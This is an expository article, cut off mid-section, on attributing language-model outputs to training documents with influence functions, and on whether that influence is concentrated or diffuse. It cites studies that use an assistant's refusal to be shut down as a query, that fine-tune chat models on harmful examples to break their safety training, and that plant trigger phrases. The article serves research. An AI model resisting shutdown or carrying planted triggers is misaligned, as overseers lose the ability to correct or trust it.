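# How a language model's behavior is attributed to individual training documents: concentrated or diffuse

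## How the influence of one document is defined and estimated

Training-data attribution estimates how much each item in a model's training set, which for a language model is a text, contributed to a particular output. Researchers use the estimates to debug models and to check whether test questions leaked into the training set, and some hope to use them to credit or pay writers. The estimates also help researchers study whether a behavior depends on a few documents or a very large number, and therefore how much any one author can shape it.

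A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. What it predicts depends on its parameters, of which a large model has billions. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, sets most of them. Developers run a huge collection of documents through the network, and an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really did come next receive a higher probability. The quantity that the optimizer pushes down is the loss. For a document $z$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

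$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta).$$

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. A token adds 0.69 nats to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

An attribution study starts from a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use among others the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington." The number to explain is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt,

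$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\theta),$$

which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens. Long completions therefore have very low values even when the model finds every token quite likely: twenty tokens at one half each come to about −13.9 nats, or a probability of one in a million.

### The question and the cost of answering it directly

The natural measure of a document's influence is counterfactual. The leave-one-out effect is the difference in $f$ between a model trained on all the data and one trained on all the data except that document. Measuring it requires no theory of how networks learn, and anyone with the hardware can do so for a single document and a small model. However, chance differences between training runs, such as the order of the data, can easily obscure such a small effect.

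Leave-one-out retraining is infeasible for a whole corpus. The English part of C4, a public collection of web text, contains 365 million passages and documents, or 160 billion tokens, according to *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Ranking them all by their leave-one-out effects would take 365 million pretraining runs, and C4 is small by current standards.

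Influence functions replace those runs with a calculation on the model already trained. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to find which data points most affected a fitted curve, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017.

### Deriving the influence function

Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the training documents and let

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta)$$

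be the average loss over them. Suppose, for the moment, that training ends exactly at $\theta^*$, the parameters that make $J$ as small as possible. Now give one document, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the training loss becomes

$$J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ is equivalent to adding one more copy of the document, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ to deleting the existing copy. The best parameters depend on the weight $\epsilon$, so we write them as $\theta^*(\epsilon)$.

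At a minimum the loss is flat in every direction. In symbols, its gradient (the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, written $\nabla$) is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ grows, and the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must be zero as well. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

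$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The Hessian records how sharply the average loss curves upward when the parameters leave $\theta^*$ in one direction or another. If $H$ has an inverse, the equation has the solution

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

That is the first-order change in the parameters. The query comes in through the chain rule, which multiplies the movement of the parameters by the sensitivity of $f$ to each of them. With the weight of one extra copy, $1/N$, the estimated change in the completion's log-probability is

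$$\text{influence}(z_m) = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

The symbol $\top$ turns the column of slopes $\nabla f$ into a row, so the product is a single number. The estimate is linear in $\epsilon$, so deleting a copy has the same estimated effect as adding one, with the opposite sign. A positive influence means that the document makes the completion more probable. Some papers track the loss on the query instead of its log-probability, which reverses the sign, and many drop the factor $1/N$, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Neither choice affects which documents matter most, but without the $1/N$ a score is no longer in nats.

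Leaving the Hessian aside, the formula compares the direction in parameter space that raises the completion's log-probability fastest with the direction that lowers the document's loss fastest. Training on the document again would move the parameters in the second direction. The influence is positive when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees and zero when they are at right angles.

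The inverse Hessian adjusts this comparison for how sharply the average training loss curves along each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, the completion's log-probability has slopes 3 and 1 along them, and the document pulls both upward with strength 2. Without the correction, the parameters contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 2 = 2, so three quarters of the score comes from the first. Now suppose the average loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the first parameter because predictions on many other documents depend on it. Dividing by curvatures of 100 and 1 leaves contributions of 0.06 and 2, so almost all of the score comes from the second parameter. Any sizable movement along the first would have worsened predictions on other documents, and training on them would have counteracted it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as a preference for influence specific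 to the concept in question over directions that disturb the model broadly.

Influence is a marginal quantity, and this matters for everything that one might want to conclude from it. The derivative describes one more copy of a document, or one fewer, with all the other documents in place. If a text contains only what the model already predicts with near certainty, its loss has almost no slope left and its influence is close to zero, even if the model learned the content from texts exactly like it. (What happens when a whole set of such texts disappears together is a separate matter, since effects need not add up.)

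### Reading a value

Since $f$ is a logarithm, adding to it multiplies the probability of the completion. An influence of 0.1 nats multiplies the probability by $e^{0.1}$, about 1.105, and an influence of 1 nat multiplies it by $e$, about 2.72. The twenty-token completion above has a probability of one in a million, so a document with an influence of 0.1 would raise it to about 1.1 in a million, and one with an influence of 1 would raise it to about 2.7 in a million.

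These factors apply to the completion as a whole. A document can make a slight difference to many tokens in a long answer, so the same influence means less for a paragraph than for a two-word name. An influence of 1 nat on "George Washington" could raise its probability from 30 percent to 80 percent. Spread over a hundred tokens, 1 nat raises the typical token's probability by about 1 percent of its value.

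### What the formula measures in a real network

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for language models. They have so many parameters that very different settings fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. At that point the Hessian may have no inverse. It may also have negative curvature in some directions, which would make the formula meaningless.

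Practitioners make two repairs. They replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs themselves as if they depended on the parameters in a straight line. This matrix never has negative curvature when the loss is a standard one such as the loss above. Then they add a small positive number $\lambda$, the damping term, along its diagonal, which guarantees that an inverse exists. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training actually stopped and $I$ for the identity matrix, the working formula is

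$$\text{influence}(z_m) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

It would be natural to regard this as a slightly blurred version of the leave-one-out effect. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that it is better understood as an approximation to something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Imagine taking the finished model and training it a little further on an objective with three parts:

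$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $h(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$, and $D$, the Bregman divergence, grows as the outputs move away from those of the finished model. For the usual losses, this first term has the same effect as training the network on the finished model's predictions instead of the true labels. The middle term gives the document its extra weight, and the last penalizes moving the parameters away from their values in the finished model. The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimizes the sum, as a function of $\epsilon$. The finished model is always the minimum at $\epsilon = 0$, whether or not training had converged, and the working formula gives the exact rate at which the PBRF changes with $\epsilon$ at that point.

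Bae and colleagues split the difference between the influence estimate and actual retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimate measures something other than the effect of retraining. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the estimate starts from the finished model; damping holds the parameters near their old values; and in an unfinished model, extra training causes many changes unrelated to the missing document. The other two are approximation errors, from treating a curved response as linear and from inverting the matrix only approximately. For each model, they removed twenty training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each part changed the network's outputs. In the neural networks, the largest of which was a two-layer language model, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference, and in most of these networks the approximation errors were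 at least ten times smaller.

They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one most people meant to measure. They argue that this quantity is still useful in practice, because finding mislabeled or unusually influential examples does not require the exact result of retraining. This defense is weaker for a writer who wonders what a model would have been like without her texts. She is asking about a different training history, but the PBRF keeps the actual history and makes a small change only to its end point. If a document helped set off a lasting reorganization early in training, this local calculation can miss it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect their estimates to miss the formation of complex circuits inside the network. Experiments are therefore needed to show how closely the estimates track actual retraining.

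### The estimators

Even the repaired formula takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, because $G$ has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. The methods in common use differ mainly in what they substitute for $G$.

**Gradient similarity** replaces the curvature matrix with the identity and scores a document by how well its gradient lines up with the query's, using either their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product approximates the effect of a training step. When the optimizer takes one plain gradient step on a document, the parameters move against that document's gradient, and the loss on the query changes by roughly the dot product of the two gradients times the step size. TracIn adds up these products over several saved stages of training; the simplest variants use only the final model. Gradient similarity does not down-weight the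 directions in parameter space on which the whole corpus depends. When Grosse and colleagues tried plain gradient dot products on a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring sequences had no noticeable relation to the queries.

**EK-FAC**, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is designed to keep as much of $G$ as a computer can hold. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the signals that enter the layer and the error signals that flow back to its output. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so it can build the block from two much smaller matrices, one for each kind of signal. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34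 million together. The eigenvalue correction then re-estimates the curvature along each direction that the small matrices define.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. They scored sequences of 512 tokens and considered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's parameters. The EK-FAC estimates matched the PBRF about as well as those from LiSSA, an older iterative method, and took a small fraction of the computing time. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction in their experiments and used the uncorrected version, K-FAC.

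Even when the inverse is quick to compute, every candidate document needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for an entire corpus takes as much computation as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues reduced this computation in two ways. First, they kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which is fast but misses any document that influences the model through its theme and not its wording. Second, they compressed the query gradients until hundreds of them fitted into memory, then scored all those queries in a single pass over millions of unfiltered sequences.

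**TrackStar** compresses the documents' gradients too. One gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the gradients of all of C4 would fill nearly 6 exabytes. TrackStar multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a short list of numbers and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It estimates curvature from the spread of these short lists, in one pass over the data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced the method and applies it to models with up to 8 billion parameters, scoring every example in the corpus without filtering for shared words. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same length, so that a few documents with enormous gradients cannot dominate every ranking. This makes its scores cosines between −1 and 1. They rank documents but cannot be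 converted into nats, so they cannot show, for example, that a document doubled the probability.

**TRAK** ("tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel") developed from datamodels, a more literal approach in which researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts each model's output from the list of examples it saw. An example's coefficient is its influence. TRAK avoids most of the retraining. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it approximates the trained network with a linear model, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and averages the scores over a few trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in any single run. The survey reports quality comparable to that of datamodels with much less computation. For a large language model, though, even a few extra training runs require a lot of computation.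 Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, count TRAK's projection among the building blocks that attribution methods now share.

**BM25** is the usual baseline, and it is a search formula that has nothing to do with neural networks. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues used for their filter, each shared token $t$ adds

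$$\log\!\left(\frac{C-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\right)$$

to a document's score, where $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n_t$ the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, a name that occurs in a hundred of them adds 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them adds 0.7. BM25 takes no account of the model, so it returns the same list for a network trained on the corpus and for one that never saw it. It is good at finding supporting documents, the ones that state the fact in the completion. Whether those are also the documents that moved the model is a question that only the other methods address, and Sindlinger and colleagues, like most who work on factual queries, report BM25 next to them for comparison.

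## Two senses of concentration and what was measured

An estimator assigns a number to each document it scores, and researchers tend to call the resulting list "sparse" or "diffuse". Both words conflate two properties of the list. The first is the top share, which is the fraction of all positive influence that comes from the highest-ranked documents, such as the top 1 percent. The second is the absolute effect, which is the size of a single document's influence in nats. A list can be concentrated by one measure and diffuse by the other.

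In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 10,000 documents each have an influence of 0.001 nats on some completion, and the other 990,000 each have an influence of 0.00001 nats. The 10,000 add up to 10 nats and the rest to 9.9, so 1 percent of the documents hold about half of the total influence. (The joint effect of many documents need not equal the sum of their individual effects.) Measured by top share, this distribution is strongly concentrated. Yet adding another copy of one of the most influential documents would multiply the completion's probability by only 1.001, for example raising it from 30 percent to 30.03 percent.

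If every influence in the example were a thousand times larger, the top share would still be one half, but a single top document would multiply the probability by 2.72. Influence can also be spread evenly while each document has a large effect. In a training set of 100 documents with an influence of 1 nat each, the top 1 percent is one document, which holds only 1 percent of the influence but nearly triples the probability.

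The right measure depends on the question. A researcher who plans to read the texts behind a behavior needs the top share, which measures how much of the influence a reading list of a given length would cover. A writer who wants to know how his own article affected a model needs the absolute effect.

A small percentage can also be a large number of texts. One percent of 5 million sequences is 50,000, which at 512 tokens each is about 26 million tokens, roughly the length of two hundred novels. Even if that top 1 percent held 90 percent of the influence, the behavior could still depend on tens of thousands of texts.

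### The measurements of 2023

Grosse and colleagues made the fullest measurements of both properties. They used four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. To find the shape of the distribution, they scored more than 5 million training sequences for each of eight queries, without first filtering for shared words. They then looked at the top 0.01 percent, about 500 sequences per query.

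They fitted seven distributions to these 500 values: a power law and six others used for extreme values, including the exponential and the Weibull. The power law fitted best for most of the queries. Under a power law, the share of sequences whose influence exceeds $x$ falls as a fixed power of $x$, so plotting that share against $x$ on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. A lower power, or exponent, means a less steep line and a heavier tail. They report the exponents for three of the queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, which are 2.1 for one labeled *paperclips_large*, 2.28 for an assistant's refusal to be shut down, and 2.57 for the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen.

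Because the best fit among seven candidates can still be poor, Grosse and colleagues ran the goodness-of-fit test from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). The test measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law and fits each of them the same way. The result is the fraction of artificial data sets whose gap is larger than the real one, and a fraction below about 0.1 makes the power law implausible. Grosse and colleagues report in the main text that the test does not reject the power law, but in their appendix two of the eight queries fail at 0.01. One of these is the water query, so its exponent of 2.57 comes from a curve that the test rejects. The refusal query passes at 0.92 and *paperclips_large* at 0.60, but the passes are not strong evidence for a power law, because the test reliably rejects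 wrong distributions only when there are enough observations, and 500 is a modest number.

To measure the top share, they used the 22-billion-parameter model. They discarded all negative influences, added up the positive ones, and computed the fraction that came from the highest-ranked sequences. The top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total, depending on the query. If all sequences had equal influence, that figure would be 1 percent. They call the measure very crude and suspect it understates the concentration, because dropping the negative influences leaves many small positive ones in the total that would otherwise cancel out.

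The absolute effects also come from the 52-billion-parameter model. Influences above 0.1 nats were rare, and no sequence exceeded 1 nat for any of the eight queries.

That ceiling does not hold for small models. Grosse and colleagues print the influence of the sequences that they show as examples, and the values for the 810-million model are always higher:

| Query | 810 million | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
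| A comic answer about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| A plan for making many paperclips | 0.910 | 0.075 |
| A proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| A word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| An assistant's statement of its goals | 0.229 | 0.088 |
| A binary search in computer code | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |

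In the first row, one sequence multiplies the small model's probability of the completion by 13, and another multiplies the large model's by 1.1. For the clips problem, Grosse and colleagues also left out five sequences for the small model that only repeat a few tokens, one of which had an influence of 1.089. They chose the examples for illustration and did not always show the top-ranked one, so the table gives no exact ratio between the two models, but the gap is wide in most rows. This is probably in part because the larger model already assigned these completions a higher probability, so any single text could raise it less.

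*Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's summary for a wider public, says that a typical response seems to fall somewhere between splicing together a handful of training examples and drawing on millions. It describes a small fraction of the data as making up most of the influence, but also calls the influence diffuse. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns the top share of the influence and the second concerns the absolute effect. "Most" is generous, however, since on the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1 percent of the data accounted for more than half of the influence only near the upper end of the range. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse likewise called the distribution very sparse but said that, in an absolute sense, a fairly large number of documents contribute significantly.

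### From small effects to many sources

Grosse and colleagues infer from the absolute values that the model learned the completions they studied from many sequences collectively, and that one sequence or a handful could not have been enough. The information content of each completion (its negative log-probability) is much more than 1 nat, but no sequence raised the log-probability by as much as 1 nat.

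The completion in which the model refuses to be shut down has 58 words. If the model gave each word a probability of one half, the completion's total negative log-probability would be about 40 nats. A training sequence with an influence of 0.1, which is already rare, would account for 1/400 of that total. A hundred such sequences would account for a quarter if their effects added up.

The conclusion is well supported against one alternative, that a model recites from a single source. If a model had learned a long passage from one document alone, deleting that document should lower the passage's log-probability by many nats. Grosse and colleagues saw no such effect. They found no query for which one sequence dominated, and the influences declined smoothly from the top of the ranking.

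However, a model may be reciting a text even when influences are small. Grosse and colleagues tested six queries consisting of famous passages that the assistant can complete from memory. For each, the top-ranked sequences contained the passage. For a query from the Gettysburg Address, the top sequence had an influence of 0.452, which multiplies the probability by 1.57. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence had an influence of 0.009. The model has plainly memorized Tolstoy's sentence, but the training data contains so many copies that adding or removing one changes the probability by less than 1 percent. A low maximum influence therefore shows that the model does not depend on any particular document, but the model may still be repeating a text that many documents share.

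To check whether the model had copied its ordinary responses, Grosse and colleagues took many of the assistant's outputs and searched the training data for documents that shared words with them, which is a good way to find copied text. Apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorization, they found no clear case in which the model had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They add that they could have missed subtler kinds of memorization.

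This search also helps because the scans can miss an influential document. Five million sequences contain about 2.6 billion tokens, and even the English part of C4 has about sixty times as many. If a completion depended on a single document in a corpus of that size, a random scan of one sixtieth of the corpus would miss it 59 times out of 60, and the remaining influences would look small and evenly spread. A search by shared words is much more likely to find such a document if the model copied its wording, but less likely if the model took only an idea from it.

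A smaller uncertainty concerns units. The formula that Grosse and colleagues print for scoring sequences omits the factor $1/N$, though they interpret the scores in nats, as if it were included. If the printed scores do lack this factor, the true effects are even smaller, which strengthens the inference that many sources contribute.

### Working the power law through

An exponent of 2.28 means little by itself. To turn it into a top share, one must first know which of two conventions it follows, and Grosse and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. The formula they print gives the fraction of sequences with an influence above $x$ as

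$$P(X>x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the value at which the tail begins. Many authors instead define $\alpha$ through the density, the relative frequency of values near $x$, which they take to be proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Adding up the density over all values above $x$ lowers the power by one, so under this convention

$$P(X>x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

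The density convention is the better reading of Grosse and colleagues' exponents because it matches what they write about the standard deviation. Under that convention, as *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) sets out, the mean is finite only for exponents above 2, and the variance, and therefore the standard deviation, only for exponents above 3. Grosse and colleagues give the same rule and state that the standard deviation is infinite for their three queries, which have exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. Under their printed formula, it would be infinite only for exponents of 2 or less, so all three queries would have a finite standard deviation. The rest of this calculation therefore uses the density convention.

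The fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation, although any actual list of 5 million scores has a finite one. If the curve is right, the standard deviation of the scores does not settle as more sequences are scanned, because occasionally a new sequence is far more influential than all the earlier ones. In a heavy tail with an exponent of 2.28, each tenfold increase in influence makes sequences about 19 times rarer ($10^{1.28}$). In an exponential distribution, by contrast, if one sequence in 10,000 exceeds some value, only one in $10^{40}$ exceeds ten times that value.

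The top share follows in two steps, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* goes through the same calculation for wealth. Let $P$ be the fraction of sequences above some threshold $x$, as in the last formula, and let $W$ be the fraction of total influence that those sequences hold. To find $W$, weight each value by its frequency, add up the products above $x$, and divide by the same sum over the whole distribution:

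$$W = \frac{\int_x^{\infty} t\cdot t^{-\alpha}\,dt}{\int_{x_{\min}}^{\infty} t\cdot t^{-\alpha}\,dt} = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-2)}.$$

This requires an exponent above 2, since otherwise the total is infinite. Eliminating $x$ between the formulas for $P$ and $W$ gives

$$W = P^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}.$$

For the refusal query, $\alpha = 2.28$. To be in the top 1 percent, a sequence needs an influence at least 36.5 times $x_{\min}$, because $36.5^{1.28}$ is about 100. The sequences above that threshold hold $36.5^{-0.28}$ of the total, or about 37 percent. The same calculation for all three exponents gives:

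| Query | Exponent | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 1% under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *paperclips_large* | 2.1 | 86% | 66% | 9% |
| Refusal to be shut down | 2.28 | 70% | 37% | 8% |
| Water | 2.57 | 56% | 19% | 6% |

For comparison, the rule that 20 percent of people hold 80 percent of the wealth corresponds to an exponent of about 2.16. The last column shows that the same published exponents would describe a much flatter distribution under a different convention.

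The shares are also very sensitive to the exponent. With 500 observations, the standard error of an estimated exponent of 2.28 is about 0.06, even if the power law is exactly right. Raising the exponent by that much lowers the share of the top 1 percent from 37 percent to about 31 percent, and lowering it by the same amount raises the share to about 43 percent.

A larger problem is that these percentages extrapolate from a fit made only to the extreme tail. Grosse and colleagues fitted their curves to 500 sequences out of 5 million. The top 1 percent is 50,000 sequences, a hundred times as many, and the calculation assumes that all 5 million follow the same law. The fit directly describes only the 500. At an exponent of 2.28, the top five of those should hold roughly 37 percent of the group's influence, though with so few sequences the share could vary a lot by chance.

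Research on wealth, where power laws have a much longer history, gives reason for caution about assuming a power law. According to *Do wealth distributions follow power laws?* (2013), the emerging view is that only the upper tail follows one, while a log-normal or gamma distribution fits the bulk of the population better. The law can fail even for the very rich, as it did for the 2003 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns more generally that quantities calculated from an assumed law may fit the data much worse than direct tests of the law suggest, and the top share is one such quantity.

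The shares that Grosse and colleagues counted directly on the 22-billion-parameter model, which range from 12 to 52 percent, are therefore better evidence than the calculated shares. Two of the three calculated shares fall within that range, and the third, 66 percent for *paperclips_large*, is above it. This comparison is rough because the exponents come from the 52-billion-parameter model.

The scan may understate the largest absolute influences, because the largest value in a sample from a power law tends to grow with the size of the sample, in proportion to $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. With an exponent $\alpha$ of 2.28, the top sequence in a corpus sixty times as large as the scan would typically be about 25 times as influential. If the scan's maximum was 0.1 nats, the corpus might hold a sequence with an influence of 2.5 nats, which would multiply the completion's probability by 12. The observation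 that no influence exceeded 1 therefore applies only to the scanned sequences, and Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed some more influential ones. For a completion that contains 40 nats, 2.5 is a small part, so the inference that it draws on many sources still holds. That inference is less secure for short completions, which contain little information.

Grosse and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate how many sequences an unfiltered scan must cover to find ten at least as influential as the ten best from a search by shared words. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million in their remaining experiments.

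### Later measurements

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports power laws among the 500 most influential documents for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and compares factual questions with reasoning questions. In one example, the top 5 percent of documents account for 20 percent of the positive influence. The top 1 percent must then account for between 4 and 20 percent, which overlaps only the lower part of the range that Grosse and colleagues found. The paper's slopes describe how influence falls with a document's rank, so they cannot be compared directly with the exponents above.

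A brief search found no other measurements of top shares or tail exponents, on larger models or whole corpora. TrackStar can score every passage in a corpus, which would remove the uncertainty about unscanned documents. But it scales all gradients to the same length, so a top share calculated from its scores would measure something different.

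## Whether the measured spread is real or an artefact of the estimates

The accuracy of the published top shares and effects in nats depends on the estimator used. Researchers have checked the estimators by comparing their results with the PBRF, by running tests in which they know which examples should rank first, and by retraining much smaller models.

### What agreement with the PBRF establishes

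Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against the PBRF, which is the result of training the finished model a little further with extra weight on one document. Close agreement means that EK-FAC accurately estimates this local effect.

Comparing EK-FAC with the PBRF cannot reveal errors that the two share. Both start from the finished model, so they could agree that a document has little influence even if retraining without it would show a large effect. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture as separate actions, and argues that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. By that standard, the comparison supports only claims about small changes in a document's weight.

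### Negative results on fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They took two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on small, specialized data sets. To save computation they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They then compared RepSim, which uses no gradients and measures how similar the model's internal activations are on two texts, with three gradient-based methods: plain gradient similarity, LiSSA, and DataInf, which approximates influence functions with little computation. They did not test EK-FAC.

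In one task, the fine-tuning set mixed 20 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers with harmless examples. When the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, a good method should have ranked one of those 20 first. With 20 harmless examples, the gradient-based methods did so for Llama 2 in 92.5 to 95 percent of cases. With 230 harmless examples, their rate fell to 0.1 to 7.3 percent, below the 8 percent expected from random guessing, while RepSim reached 97.7 percent. The gradient-based methods did somewhat better on Mistral, at 10 to 21 percent.

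Results on the other tasks were mixed. For Llama 2, the gradient-based methods matched simple arithmetic problems to examples of the same type in 98 or 99 percent of cases, but the figure was only 14 to 39 percent on ten kinds of grammatical transformation. When Li, Zhao and colleagues planted secret trigger phrases in the fine-tuning data, accuracy was above 70 percent with one phrase and at most 43 percent with five.

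The examples expected to be influential may not be the ones that are. This objection is weak for the harmful examples, which as a group clearly caused the behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on them alone raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.24 to 91 percent, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left it at 0.48 percent. The objection is stronger for the other tasks, where an example's category is used as a proxy for its influence.

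Li, Zhao and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Damping removes the curvature correction.** They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, so that once damping is added its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to gradient similarity. LiSSA and gradient similarity did indeed score almost the same in most tests. But low rank alone is not enough. In a direction with curvature $h$, the formula multiplies by $1/(h+\lambda)$, which is close to $1/\lambda$ only where $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $h = 10$, the factor is 0.099 and not 10. The correction disappears only when the damping is large compared with the curvature.
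- **Fine-tuning has no clear end point.** The formula assumes that training has converged, but the accuracy of the gradient-based methods was unstable from one saved stage of fine-tuning to the next.
- **Changes in parameters need not match changes in behavior.** Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful examples broke the model's safety training. This is the least convincing of the three, because influence functions do not score distance. They multiply the movement by the query's gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different influence.

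These failures occurred with small fine-tuning sets, so they do not show that EK-FAC scores are wrong for pretraining text. But the methods that failed are based on the same formula, so those scores may be unreliable too.

### Noise between training runs

The direct way to check a document's estimated influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single comparison reveals little because training starts from random parameters and reads the data in random order, so the same data give a different model each time. The paper treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one example from a large data set shifts this distribution very slightly, so the difference between two runs is mostly due to chance.

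Suppose a completion's log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and one document raises it by 0.01 nats. With $n$ runs that include the document and $n$ that leave it out, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. For the effect to be twice the standard error, $n$ must be 800, which means 1,600 training runs for one document. An effect of 0.001 nats would take 160,000 runs.

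Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the problem in small image classifiers. They trained on 150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs, left out each image in turn, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. The average p-value for an image's true effect was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the image had no effect, and researchers usually look for values below 0.05. These values probably understate the noise, because the test counts every pairing of a model trained with the image and a model trained without it as a separate observation. A few images did have consistent effects. However, each image in the set of 150 is 0.7 percent of the data, a far larger share than any document has in a pretraining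 corpus.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining does not by itself discredit an estimator, because the retraining results are noisy too. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how training converges, following a document's effect through a long training run leads to the influence function formula, even without a single best set of parameters. Their experiments use small tasks outside language. In one, a simple regression, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An example can therefore matter by making an outcome more reliable, and a top share calculated from average effects would leave out that influence.

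### Retraining with the noise averaged out

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a language model enough times to average out much of the noise. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. Before calculating any scores, they picked 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters and read the remaining data in the same order, so most of the chance variation canceled out.

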